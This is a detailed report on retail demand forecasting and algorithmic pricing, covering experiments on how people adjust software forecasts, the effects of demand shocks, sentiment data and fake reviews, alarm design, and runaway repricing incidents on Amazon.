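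The University of Arkansas' *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting* reports that Brau and colleagues compared the methods in a laboratory experiment and in a field study that used more than three million events at a partner company. Human-guided learning was more accurate than ordinary adjustment, statistical correction of human forecasts, averaging human and software forecasts, and using human forecasts as a model input. It performed about as well as integrative judgement learning, and better in some circumstances. Marking an event also takes less skill than estimating its effect, so retailers can more easily give the job to store staff who know about a local festival but have never produced a forecast.

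Researchers have also begun to automate forecast adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) uses a large language model agent to revise a statistical forecast, allowing it only a limited set of changes backed by evidence. This addresses undocumented adjustments, which make it hard to learn later why someone changed a forecast.

Human-guided learning works best for events that recur, such as promotions and public holidays. When an event happens for the first time, the algorithm has no earlier cases from which to estimate its effect, so a person has to guess how large it will be.

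## Laboratory experiments on why people accept or reject algorithmic advice

Company records show which prices and forecasts people changed, but rarely why. In a laboratory, researchers can fix the right answer in advance and vary one thing at a time, such as who supposedly made a forecast or whether participants may override it. This lets them distinguish automation bias, where people check an algorithm's advice too little, from algorithm aversion, where people reject the advice even when the algorithm does better than their own judgement.

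Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it forecast better than they did. In 2018 they reported that people used an imperfect algorithm more if they could modify its output, even slightly. But *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* notes in its review of this work that participants made frequent changes, which reduced accuracy. It also describes a 2017 forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, in which a single visible error made people rely less on an algorithm's advice, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect.

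The classic work on automation bias comes from aviation. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students monitoring a simulated cockpit with an automated aid missed events the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid noticed nearly all of them. Dataconomy (2025) reported that executives became worse at forecasting Nvidia's share price when they used ChatGPT, but this evidence is weaker because the test covered one company and the chatbot had no live market data.

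Acceptance and override rates alone can't show whether people are following bad advice or rejecting good advice. In *Not So Averse After All*, Weißenberger, Prinz and Kotzian describe the evidence for algorithm aversion as mixed and criticise the usual ways of measuring it.

### What changes when a forecast carries the label "AI"

In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) describe two laboratory experiments and a field study on how people treat forecasts from AI and from traditional models. In the laboratory, they varied what they told participants about the type of algorithm and whether it performed poorly or improved over time.

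Labeling forecasts as AI-generated had no significant effect by itself. Participants lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, whatever the label, and made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. But when the algorithm performed poorly, they made larger adjustments if they believed the forecasts came from AI. Aloysius, one of the researchers, explains that people expect more from AI and are therefore more disappointed when it does badly.

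The field study used about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. McKinley and colleagues again found that people reacted more strongly to poor performance from AI. Unlike the laboratory participants, the retailer's staff also adjusted AI forecasts more overall. The AI label may not have caused that difference, because the new system also produced different forecasts and its users had less experience with it.

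Reacting differently to equal errors is a bias, but the stronger reaction isn't always the worse one. Suppose a traditional system and an AI system made the same error last month, and both now forecast 140 units. A planner cuts the traditional forecast to 125 and the AI forecast to 110. If demand turns out to be 100, the adjusted AI forecast is closer. If last month's error was a fluke and demand is 140, the larger cut creates the larger error. McKinley and colleagues give the direction of the effect but not its size, so a retailer can't use their summary to estimate how much the AI label would cost it.

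Aloysius recommends that planners step in only when they know about a special event that is missing from the system's data, such as a supplier strike. To follow this advice, they have to recognise which information is worth acting on.

### Useful information and hype

Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, ran an experiment with 88 students who had taken a business forecasting course. For each of a dozen products, the students saw past sales, a software forecast and comments about a coming promotion, and could adjust the forecast by any percentage. Sroginis told them that promotions raised sales by 50 per cent on average.

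Some students received forecasts that ignored the promotion and needed a large increase, while others received forecasts that already included it and were best left unchanged. The comments covered the campaign, market research and what Sroginis calls hype, such as a marketing director's "I can smell success already and it's sweet." Hype and market research never had any predictive value. Favourable comments about the campaign were predictive in half of the groups, where they came with a further 25 per cent rise in the promotion's effect.

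In the same design, students adjusted too little when forecasts ignored the promotion and made unnecessary changes when forecasts included it. Students whose forecasts ignored the promotion should have raised them by about 40 per cent in the ordinary version and 60 per cent in the version with informative comments. Although they knew the forecasts were incomplete, they raised them by only 16 and 29 per cent respectively. These changes still reduced the error by 31 and 47 per cent. Students whose forecasts already included the promotion changed 70 per cent of them in the ordinary version and 83 per cent in the version with comments. Their average changes were small, but error rose by 25 per cent in the ordinary version. The 8 per cent rise in the other version was not statistically significant.

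Hype influenced the students' forecasts more than it should have. Among students whose forecasts didn't account for the promotion, final forecasts were about 9 per cent higher when they marked a hype comment as useful. Informative campaign comments had an average effect of about 6 per cent, far below the 25 per cent that Sroginis had built in. The 9 per cent isn't a clean estimate of hype's effect, because the students chose which comments to mark and those who were already optimistic may have marked more hype.

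Explanations of why earlier promotions had succeeded or failed made no detectable difference. The students did respond to how much the last promotion had increased sales, which suggests that they used that result without considering whether its causes would recur.

A second person won't necessarily remove this optimism. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) studied supervisors who had to choose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision of it. The supervisors remained over-optimistic even when the researchers told them how likely revisions were to improve forecasts overall.

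### Breaking the information into parts

People might give comments the wrong weight because they see too much information at once. In another experiment, Sroginis showed some participants all the comments in one block, while others opened them through three buttons labelled "promotions", "marketing research" and "other". The final sample of 188 was mostly people recruited online, with some students. Each made ten forecasts, including two for practice.

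| Forecast and presentation | Adjustment needed | Average adjustment | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores promotion, one block | +53% | +31.9% | −31% |
| Ignores promotion, three parts | +49% | +21.7% | −26% |
| Includes promotion, one block | +1% | +10.6% | +95% |
| Includes promotion, three parts | −1% | +2.9% | +56% |

When the forecast already included the promotion, people's changes made it worse, but less so when the comments were split. When the forecast needed a large increase, splitting the comments made people even more cautious, and their changes helped slightly less. Sroginis concludes that splitting the comments improves forecasting, but these averages support that only when the forecast already included the promotion.

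Participants became more selective when the comments were split into three parts. When the forecast ignored the promotion, they marked 66 per cent of the useful comments and 56 per cent of the useless ones with a single block, compared with 53 and 34 per cent with three parts. The gap therefore widened from 10 to 19 percentage points. Sroginis attributes this to a lighter mental load. Participants also had to click a button to see each group of comments, and that extra effort could have reduced the number they marked and the size of their adjustments. A retailer could use this layout to discourage unnecessary adjustments once it has made sure that its forecasts already include promotions.

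### A pricing algorithm that people could override

When competitors set prices, an override also affects what the rival does next. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* tested this with 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each ran one of two firms that sold the same product and had no costs. In every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers, willing to pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper firm or split evenly between the firms if the prices were equal. Each match had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and everyone played five matches.

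In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Suppose two firms each earn 120 a round when both charge 4. If one cuts its price to 3, it wins all the customers and earns 180, but only until its rival responds.

The algorithm had learned its pricing strategy by playing against other algorithms. It charges 4 as long as both firms charged 4 in the previous round. After a price cut it charges 1, and it returns to 4 only when both firms have charged 1 in the same round. A rival that cuts its price to 3 therefore earns 210 over two rounds (180, then 30), compared with 240 if it stays at 4. All participants practised against the algorithm before the matches began.

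A third of the participants set prices without an algorithm. Another third could let it set all their prices for a whole match, and the rest could receive its recommendations and override them. Being able to override the algorithm made people more willing to use it. Across the five matches, about 82 per cent used it when they could override it, compared with 53 per cent when they could not. Use declined over time in both groups.

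Many participants who received the algorithm's advice didn't follow it. When it recommended a price of 4, they chose a different price between 21 and 50 per cent of the time, depending on the match. When it recommended a price of 1, between 32 and 43 per cent charged more.

| Average market price (the lower of the two) | First match | Last match |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 |
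| Recommendations available, with override | 2.09 | 2.22 |

By the last match, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than among people alone. The result is clearer for recommendations than for full delegation. Delegation raised prices in the first match, which lasted 56 of the 102 rounds, and made no significant difference over all five matches.

Overrides lowered prices partly because they prolonged punishments. Suppose one firm cuts its price to 3 and, as punishment, the algorithm recommends 1 to both firms. One participant accepts, but the other thinks 1 is too low and charges 4. Every customer buys at 1, and because the firms didn't both charge 1, the algorithm recommends 1 again. A punishment should last about one round, but the average was 1.91 rounds, and 3.06 when only one firm used the algorithm. The longest lasted 21 rounds.

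Under full delegation, algorithm users lost profit because of rivals who set their own prices. In 44 of the 127 markets with one algorithm and one person, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then charged 1 to restore the high price. A person who follows this strategy exactly earns 105 a round instead of 120 and leaves the algorithm's user with 15. In the experiment, users who faced this strategy earned 21.1 a round, compared with 90.4 in the other mixed markets. The researchers infer that the people who used this strategy cared more about beating their opponent than about their own profit, and that the losses discouraged others from using the algorithm again.

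Customers would have bought at any price up to 4, so a lower price was a pure saving for them. In the last match, the 60 customers together paid about 54 less per round when firms received recommendations they could override than when people set prices on their own.

Part of that gap arose because people without an algorithm learned to collude, which is easier for two sellers than for ten. In a market where people already compete hard, the same algorithm might not lower prices. *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) finds that algorithmic advice can help competitors coordinate tacitly, with stronger effects when each receives individual recommendations. Petrol stations, covered with the consumer audits, also had higher margins where both of two local rivals used pricing algorithms. A human in the loop is therefore not a reliable safeguard against collusion.

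### From ten products to thousands

Sroginis's online participants had 20 minutes to review ten products. At that pace, one person would need 1,300 hours to review an average Zalando category. The participants changed between 83 and 95 per cent of the forecasts, while people set only about 7 per cent of Zalando's prices. An experiment that presents every product with a box for adjustments can't show how often a busy merchant would step in. It may also understate automation bias, because participants in a short session haven't already approved 3,000 prices that day.

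The stakes were small too. Participants in the pricing experiment earned €18.61 on average, and the online forecasters received a fixed £2. Sroginis found that payments and prizes made no difference to the students' performance, but this is weak evidence about the effect of an annual bonus or a manager's disapproval. Higher stakes don't guarantee better use of advice. Zara's managers rejected revenue-maximising recommendations even though they were paid partly on revenue.

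Experience could change the direction of the errors. Planners at the UK retailer whose forecasting process inspired Sroginis's design mainly cut forecasts for promotional periods, whereas the participants raised them on average. The students also got no feedback on their accuracy until the end of the experiment, while merchants can compare their decisions with sales every week.

Participants could not phone a supplier or visit a shop, so they had only the information on the screen. Sroginis had made much of that information useless, so these experiments measure the harm from bad information better than the value of good information. She had also made the promotional forecasts correct on average, so changing most of them was clearly a mistake in the experiment. It might be reasonable for a merchant whose software has just produced wrong forecasts for three promotions in a row.

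## Demand shocks and sentiment signals that mislead forecasts

A demand shock is a sudden change in demand that the model did not predict from past data. In ordinary weeks, a planner's adjustment makes a forecast somewhat better or worse. During a shock, sales records become misleading, often for thousands of products at once. People then have to decide how much of the software's output to trust.

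The 2020 Covid-19 pandemic is the best-known example of a demand shock, but Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022) wrote in *Post-script* that by September 2021 they had found no published research on how it affected forecasting at individual retailers.

### A temporary spike that looks permanent

Suppose each extra dollar on the price of the $13 product loses ten sales a week. The software is programmed with this figure and estimates the overall level of demand from the last four weeks. A rumour of a shortage brings in 150 customers one week instead of 70. Averaged with three normal weeks, the spike moves the forecast from 200 − 10*p* to 220 − 10*p*. The software raises the price to $14 and orders 80 units, but true demand at $14 is 60.

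The wrong price costs just $10 a week, but the order leaves 20 units unsold. The forecast stays too high for four weeks, until the spike drops out of the average. A 20-week average would raise the price by only 20 cents, but the software would then take 20 weeks to catch up with a permanent increase in demand, so no window suits both temporary spikes and permanent increases.

During the pandemic, retailers faced temporary and lasting changes in demand at the same time. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma describe enormous sales increases when shops promoted staples such as olive oil, probably because people were hoarding. They doubted that promotions would work so well again, but expected higher demand for face masks and hand sanitiser to last for years. Demand also jumped for jigsaw puzzles and cat litter boxes, which few people would have predicted.

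Instacart, a US grocery delivery service, uses a model to predict whether a store will have an item in stock. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent after customers began stockpiling in mid-March. Instacart had been training the model on several weeks of data. It cut this to ten days at most and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June accuracy was back to about 85 per cent, though some of the recovery may have come from calmer shops. A pricing model trained on the same weeks would have had similar trouble.

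Smaller breaks are common. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) tested for sudden changes in hourly demand in each area that a delivery platform served, and found at least one break in 15 per cent of the hours. The test scans the whole record afterwards, so it doesn't show how quickly software would have detected a break.

### Purchases brought forward

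Customers who expect a price rise may buy early and then stay away. If 40 people buy the $13 product a week early to avoid a tariff, and the software bases each forecast on the previous week alone, its forecast for the following week will be too high.

| Week | True demand | Software's price | Units sold | Profit | Profit if the price stays at $13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: customers buy early | 240 − 10*p* | $13 | 110 | $770 | $770 |
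| 2: demand dips | 160 − 10*p* | $15 | 10 | $90 | $210 |
| 3: demand is normal | 200 − 10*p* | $11 | 80 | $400 | $490 |

The software sets its highest price when customers have stopped buying and its lowest when they come back. It also orders 90 units for the second week, of which the shop sells ten. The software forecasts sales of 50 for the third week, so the 80 left over seem more than enough, but 90 customers turn up and the shop sells out.

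According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), US retail and restaurant sales rose 1.7 per cent in March 2025, when people rushed to buy cars before a 25 per cent duty, and 0.1 per cent in April. Software that treated March's sales growth as a trend would have forecast far too high.

In everyday shopping, by contrast, *Paying More and Buying Less* (Hacıoğlu-Hoke and Feler, 2026) found no evidence of stockpiling. Households that had said they would stockpile bought less once the tariffs began. The study followed the purchases of 126,448 US households through 2024 and 2025, covering groceries, clothing, electronics and similar goods, but not vehicles. By comparing categories with high and low exposure to the tariffs, it estimates that an average increase in exposure raised prices by 1 to 2 per cent and cut spending by roughly 4 per cent.

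A grocer that raised its forecasts in early 2025 because customers were talking about stocking up would therefore probably have ordered too much. Shoppers could still have rushed to buy particular products without this showing in the averages. The paper is also preliminary work by Federal Reserve Board staff.

Retailers also bring purchases forward, which can mislead their suppliers. In July 2026, James (2026), in *Retailers stock up ahead of expected tariff changes*, reported a surge of imports at major ports as companies tried to avoid new tariffs. If a shop that normally orders 70 units a week orders 210 at once and then nothing for a fortnight, its supplier sees orders surge and then collapse, although shoppers bought 70 units every week.

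### Empty shelves after a rush

When a product is out of stock, sales records understate demand, as in the earlier example of the late delivery. Panic buying makes the records harder to correct because it inflates sales just before the shelves empty. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that individual products in individual stores very often have zero sales, which can mean either an empty shelf or a lack of interest.

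Suppose weekly sales are 70, 170, 0, 0 and 70, where the 170 is panic buying and the zeros are weeks when the product was out of stock. The average is 62, close to normal demand of 70. Removing only the zeros raises the average to 103, and removing only the spike lowers it to 35, so either partial correction gives a much worse estimate than leaving the data alone. Removing all three abnormal weeks gives 70, which is why Fildes, Kolassa and Ma advise retailers to mark both the stock-outs and the panic purchases before them as uninformative.

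Another option is to estimate the missing sales from the rate at which a product sold while it was available, as Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*. If 60 units sell in the first four hours of a 12-hour day, that rate gives 180 for the whole day. During a panic, though, customers rush in early, so the morning rate would overstate demand for the day. A stock-out can also create a false spike in demand for a substitute, as when customers who can't find one brand of flour buy another.

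### When a price change gets the credit

A shock can distort what the software learns from price changes, as the unrecorded festival did in the earlier example. Adulyasak and colleagues give the example of the pandemic, when shoppers made fewer trips and bought more each time. Software that recommends promotions might attribute the larger baskets to whichever promotion was running and recommend it again. They present this as a risk and don't report an actual case.

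The effect on prices can be severe. Suppose a shop cuts the price of the $13 product to $12 in the same week that a heatwave raises demand to 260 − 10*p*. Sales go from 70 to 140. Software that doesn't account for the heatwave estimates that each $1 price cut adds 70 sales, which implies demand of 980 − 70*p* and a best price of $10. It orders 280 units for the next week, but the shop sells 100.

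The next forecast is no better, because the line that best fits all three weeks is about 170 − 5.7*p*. The software now underestimates price sensitivity and recommends nearly $18. At that price the shop earns about $250, about half what it would earn at $13. Real systems use more than three weeks of data, which reduces these swings, but a shock that affects a whole department can distort thousands of estimates in the same direction.

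Tariffs create the same difficulty. Spending fell by three to four times as much as prices rose, so Hacıoğlu-Hoke and Feler attribute much of the fall to households' caution. Suppose a shop's prices rise by 1.5 per cent and its sales fall by 4 per cent. If the software attributes the whole fall to the price, it will estimate an elasticity of about −2.7. The rule from the first section would then give a best margin of 37.5 per cent of the price, compared with 54 per cent for the $13 product.

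Price sensitivity can also change. Adulyasak and colleagues point out that early in the pandemic people bought hand sanitiser at unprecedented prices, which a model trained on earlier data could not have predicted. (The law on emergency price rises comes up with the consumer audits.)

### What social data add to a forecast

Retailers can't detect a shock from past sales before it begins, so they also look for signals outside their own records. A sentiment signal is a measure of public mood or attention, taken from posts, reviews, searches or news and used as a model input.

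In *The Operational Value of Social Media Information*, Cui, Gallino and colleagues (2018) tested such a signal at an online clothing retailer. They combined the retailer's sales, advertising and promotion records with public Facebook data to forecast daily sales. According to SmartCompany, the retailer had more than 300,000 followers, and the researchers used software to classify each comment as positive, negative or neutral.

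| Forecast | Average error | Error on a day with 1,000 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own | 11.97% | about 120 |
| Best new model, without Facebook data | 7.21% | about 72 |
| Best new model, with Facebook data | 5.73% | about 57 |

Facebook data reduced the forecast error by about a fifth, but roughly three quarters of the total improvement over the company's forecast came from a better model that used no social data. SmartCompany also reports that a poor model with Facebook data could do worse than the baseline without it. A retailer should improve its ordinary forecasting before it pays for a sentiment feed.

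Fashion retailers may gain more from social media data, because they buy stock before they have any sales to learn from. *The Value of Social Media Data in Fashion Forecasting* covers two clothing retailers and one footwear retailer. Its models predicted demand for colours and fits months ahead, with errors 24 to 57 per cent lower than under current practice. The social data came from Twitter and Google searches, according to INFORMS's *The Predictive Power of Social Media* (2023). Cui and colleagues' results suggest some caution, since some of the improvement over current practice may come from better modelling rather than from social data. A narrower study, *Unveiling the power of social networks in demand prediction*, found that likes, comments and shares improved forecasts for one shoe in two colours.

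Fildes, Kolassa and Ma cite a 2019 review that was critical of online search data, and wrote in 2021 that they had seen no convincing evidence against its conclusions. The later fashion study provides at least some evidence against them.

### Attention, mood and the intention to buy

Cui and colleagues don't explain why Facebook data helped. Antonio Moreno, one of the researchers, told SmartCompany that the data might reflect customers' attention to the brand, along with word of mouth. Attention can predict sales in normal times but mislead forecasters during a demand shock, because things people can't or won't buy also attract attention.

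Adulyasak and colleagues describe how, in March 2020, online searches for toilet paper, hand sanitiser and flour surged and people complained on social media about empty shelves. A model that counted mentions would have forecast more demand, but one that scored mood might have forecast less, even though customers were angry because they wanted products they couldn't find.

Some signals mostly measure the retailer's own activity. *Investigation of Social Media Metrics* (2025) found that the best predictors of demand for one company's promotional products came from its paid Facebook advertising. Such a signal may be useful, but it is a poor independent check on public interest.

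General consumer mood is an even weaker guide. US retail sales rose by 0.6 per cent in June 2025 despite widespread worry about jobs and tariffs, CFO Dive reported. The 2026 holiday season has begun similarly. In October, nearly half of shoppers were worried about affording gifts (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Nearly half of shoppers are worried about affording holiday gifts this year*). James (2026) reported in *Shoppers expect less for more this holiday season* that some projections showed spending falling. But nearly 220 million people shopped between Thanksgiving and Cyber Monday, up from 203 million a year earlier and well above expectations.

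That turnout doesn't prove the worried shoppers wrong. If each person spent about 8 per cent less than last year, total spending would be unchanged, and some people may have bought their presents earlier. The National Retail Federation, the trade body that published the count, did not change its sales forecast for the season (Howland, 2026, *NRF sticks to holiday forecast even after record Black Friday*).

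Asking people what they intend to do helps only sometimes. Hacıoğlu-Hoke and Feler linked a survey of about 21,000 households to their purchases. Higher-income households that said they would cut back did so. But plans to switch to other products didn't predict switching, and households that planned to switch or stockpile could end up doing the opposite.

Signals that once predicted demand can also stop predicting it. *DemandLens* (2025) reports that Covid death rates tracked changes in demand more closely than case counts during the first lockdowns, while case counts predicted purchases better later. Social media trends can end even sooner. If a recipe is popular for two weeks but extra flour takes three weeks to arrive, the order will only add to leftover stock.

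### Bots, sarcasm and fake reviews

Bots can raise a count of posts or likes without any customers being involved. Suppose a model adds ten units of demand for every 100 extra mentions, and a network of bots posts 1,000 mentions. The forecast for the $13 product then rises by 100 units, the same false spike that the price caps contained earlier.

Sarcasm causes errors when software sorts comments by mood. A program might count "Lovely, it fell apart in a week" as praise and raise the forecast. It might also count "Great, sold out again" as praise, but that comment does suggest demand because the writer wanted to buy. A signal with such errors can still be useful, and Cui and colleagues' forecasts improved despite any comments their software misread. But a sudden change in the amount of sarcasm or automated posting would break the relationship the model had learned.

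For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to write fake reviews. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back. The team identified about 1,500 products in these groups and tracked them on Amazon.

After the recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Average sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks, and sales dropped significantly after the campaigns ended. The share of one-star reviews then rose, which suggests that many buyers felt misled.

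Those figures alone don't show that the reviews caused the sales, because sellers also advertised more and cut prices slightly. To isolate the effect, He and colleagues used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before this period didn't get the usual boost, so they served as a comparison group. *The Market for Fake Reviews*, the published version of the study, describes the causal effect on sales as large.

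This is harder for a forecaster to handle than a bot attack because some of the extra demand is real, coming from honest customers who buy more while the rating is high. But the sales record also includes purchases by reviewers who got a refund, and the increase ends with the campaign. A model that treats the increase as lasting will forecast too much demand, as it would after any temporary spike.

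Waiting for the platform to remove fake reviews won't prevent this. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average. By then, a model retrained every week would have used them about 14 times. Using only reviews from verified purchases wouldn't help either, because the paid reviewers had bought the product. Hollenbeck explains in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that fake reviews are hard to spot because their writers are paid to get past Amazon's filter.

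Fake reviews may also affect honest sellers' forecasts. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a later study of Amazon, examines how fake reviews make shoppers distrust ratings in general. If shoppers pay less attention to ratings, even a genuine improvement in a product's rating will raise sales by less than the model predicts.

These studies measure forecasts, sales and ratings, but none traces a bad retail price to a sentiment signal. The nearest case comes from finance. In *Fried Circuits*, Robitzki mentions a firm whose software recommended investments from the tone of news stories and became unreliable in 2020, when almost all the news was negative. The article gives no figure for any loss. A false signal could raise a price through the steps described above, but how often this happens in shops is unknown.

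### How quickly an alarm can sound

Adulyasak and colleagues recommend monitoring forecasts continuously and mention tracking signals as one way to do it. A tracking signal shows whether errors are piling up in one direction:

tracking signal = sum of forecast errors ÷ mean absolute size of the errors

Suppose a retailer has set the alarm to sound when the signal reaches 4, and demand exceeds the forecast by 30 units in the first week of a shock, 60 in the second and 80 in the third. The errors add up to 170 and their average size is about 56.7, so the signal, which is the first figure divided by the second, is 3. It would also be 3 if each error were ten times as large. When all the errors have the same sign, their sum is the average size multiplied by the number of weeks, so the signal equals the number of weeks and can't reach 4 before the fourth week, however large the shock.

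The solution is to divide by the typical error from a calm period, which a shock can't inflate. If that error is 10 units, the alarm sounds in the second week:

| Week | Error | Sum of errors | Divided by the average error so far | Divided by the calm-period error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 80 | 170 | 3 | 17 |

The delay is worst when the calculation has just started, for example with a new product or after a reset. If the average also included 20 calm weeks with errors of 10 units that cancelled out, the signal would reach about 6.8 in the second week.

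Sensitive alarms also go off by chance. If a forecast is 10 units too high or too low at random each week, the sum of its errors has about a 45 per cent chance of being at least 40 units from zero after 16 weeks, which is enough to trigger the alarm even though nothing has changed. Retailers therefore need to restart the sum regularly or give recent errors more weight, without changing the calm-period figure.

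Empty shelves delay the alarm too. If the forecast is 70 and the shop has only 80 units to sell each week, the recorded error can't exceed 10, even if 300 people want the product. The calm-period version would take four weeks to reach 4, but the empty-shelf alert mentioned earlier would sound in the first week.

Another approach, suggested by Adulyasak and colleagues, is to monitor a few products and stores that have been early indicators in the past, such as urban stores, where panic buying is likely to begin before it reaches rural ones.

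### What to do once the alarm sounds

Freezing prices is the quickest response. In the tariff example, keeping the price at $13 would have earned $210 more over three weeks than following the software. A freeze also makes the data easier to interpret, because any change in sales must have a cause other than price. But if demand has permanently risen to 300 − 10*p*, the freeze costs $250 a week, even with enough stock to meet demand. Staff also have to stop the orders separately, as they do when they halt the software.

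During panic buying, a limit on units per customer may do more than any change in price. It works best early, while there is still stock to share. Adulyasak and colleagues cite research estimating that a tool that detects panic buying and chooses such limits could increase access to essential products by about 57 per cent. The estimate is based on records from 42 stores, not a trial of the tool. In 2020, Instacart built a tool that let retailers send it their limits, which came to cover more than 25,000 stores.

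Excluding abnormal weeks keeps a shock out of later forecasts, provided that the shock is temporary and someone marks every affected week. A retailer that had excluded every pandemic week would have lost the evidence that people now wanted hand sanitiser. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma describe a less drastic method that keeps the data in the model and marks each phase of the disruption. The model can then estimate the effect of a lockdown separately from normal demand, although each marker adds another effect to estimate.

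Adulyasak and colleagues suggest mixing data from before and after the shock and adjusting the proportions until the model performs well. Old data are still useful because many habits survive the shock, such as buying buns with hot dogs.

Switching to a simpler model is another option. Kahn (2020) reports a proposal that companies keep two kinds of model, an efficient but fragile one for normal conditions and a sturdier one for extreme events. Switching may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma found that the winning method in a forecasting competition with Walmart data beat exponential smoothing, a simple technique that gives recent sales more weight, on only 58.5 per cent of individual product and store combinations. However, the competition didn't test the methods in a shock, and a false spike can distort a simple model's forecasts as easily as a complicated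 one's.

Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *Learning to Price*, report that their pricing algorithm adapts rapidly to shocks. Rapid adaptation helps if demand has really changed, but if 1,000 bots caused the shock, a slower algorithm would do less harm.

Instacart also found a way to respond without retraining its model. The model estimates the chance that an item is in stock, and a separate threshold determines whether customers can order it. In its account of the pandemic, Instacart explains that models need many observations to adapt to an abrupt change, so in the meantime staff can adjust the threshold for each retailer, location or category. A stricter threshold means fewer ordered items turn out to be missing, but it also hides some available items. The company doesn't report how much the thresholds contributed on their own.

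It is often impossible to tell from sales data whether a shock will last, but a person may know. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma report that human judgement replaced models for many products early in the pandemic, though they warn against abandoning models altogether. Seasonal patterns may survive even when the level of sales has changed completely, and a planner working from scratch could easily overlook them.

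How a retailer asks for this knowledge affects the answer. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Some were told that the company aimed to avoid running out 98.5 per cent of the time, and others that the target was 85 per cent. The target does not affect demand, yet people tended to forecast too much when it was high, especially during promotions. A request for a new forecast during a shortage might well produce the same bias, because people are worried about empty shelves.

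It is safer to ask for facts and let the software calculate their effect, as in human-guided learning. A store manager can report that the shelf was empty from Tuesday, that the rival across the road has closed for good, or that the queue outside was for a one-day event. Each fact helps separate a lasting change from a temporary one.

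## Case reports: runaway repricing and shops run by AI agents

Pricing software can also fail without a demand shock. If two programs set prices in response to each other and nobody has set a limit, they can push both prices to absurd levels. The best-known example involved an out-of-print biology book.

### Two sellers and a $23 million book

In 2011 Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, found a new copy of *The Making of a Fly* listed on Amazon for more than $1 million. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering the book. According to his account, quoted in Adweek, over the following week profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and a few hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

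Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. A seller with a better reputation, or one that would have to buy the book from its rival before shipping it, might reasonably charge 27 per cent more. The trouble came from the combination. If bordeebook's price is *B* today, tomorrow it will be:

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *B* ≈ 1.268*B*

After *n* days the price is *B* × 1.268ⁿ. Prices grow without limit if the product of the two multipliers is greater than one, shrink towards zero if it is less than one, and stay constant if it is exactly one. Since profnath used 0.9983, bordeebook's multiplier would have had to be no more than about 1.0017 to keep prices from growing.

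A price of $135 that grows by 26.8 per cent a day passes $1 million in 38 days and reaches $23.7 million in 51. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), profnath then noticed and intervened. At that growth rate, the book had cost more than $1 million for about two weeks before either seller acted.

The next day profnath charged $106.23, and bordeebook's rule set its price at $134.97. The sellers probably lost only the chance to sell a book at an ordinary price. But resetting the price didn't fix the rules, and if both had kept running, the book would have passed $1 million again in less than six weeks. A price cap on either listing would have limited both prices. If bordeebook had capped its price at $200, it would have reached the cap on the second day, and profnath would have settled at $199.66.

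### Penny prices on a Friday evening

Runaway price cuts do more damage than runaway increases because customers buy at the low prices. RepricerExpress, a program from a company in Derry, automatically adjusted independent sellers' prices on Amazon's UK site to keep them competitive. Fortune (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop that cut prices to a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) places the error between 7pm and 8pm on Friday 12 December 2014, in the busiest season of the year.

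If two sellers each charge 1 per cent less than the other, the price falls by 1.99 per cent every round, meaning each time both have repriced. A £20 item would fall to a penny after about 380 rounds, which could take less than an hour if the software reprices every few seconds. A minimum price for each seller would stop the fall.

RepricerExpress had such a minimum. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* explains that the software was meant never to go below the price each seller had set, but somehow ignored that limit. The sellers had relied on the software to enforce the minimum, and it failed to do so.

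Bold (2014) reports that the wrong prices lasted about an hour and that the company took a few more hours to restore the old ones where it could. The owner of Go2Games, a video games retailer, told Channel 4 News that his company had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. Fortune reports that some sellers lost up to $30,000.

Sellers who packed their own orders could still cancel them, and Amazon promised not to penalise anyone who did. Those who relied on Amazon's warehouses had less time to act. EcommerceBytes reported that Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the affected orders. The site also published advice to choose a repricing tool with double or triple checks, but extra checks inside one program can fail together. A separate check at dispatch, such as a hold on any order priced below half its cost, would have worked even with the repricing software broken.

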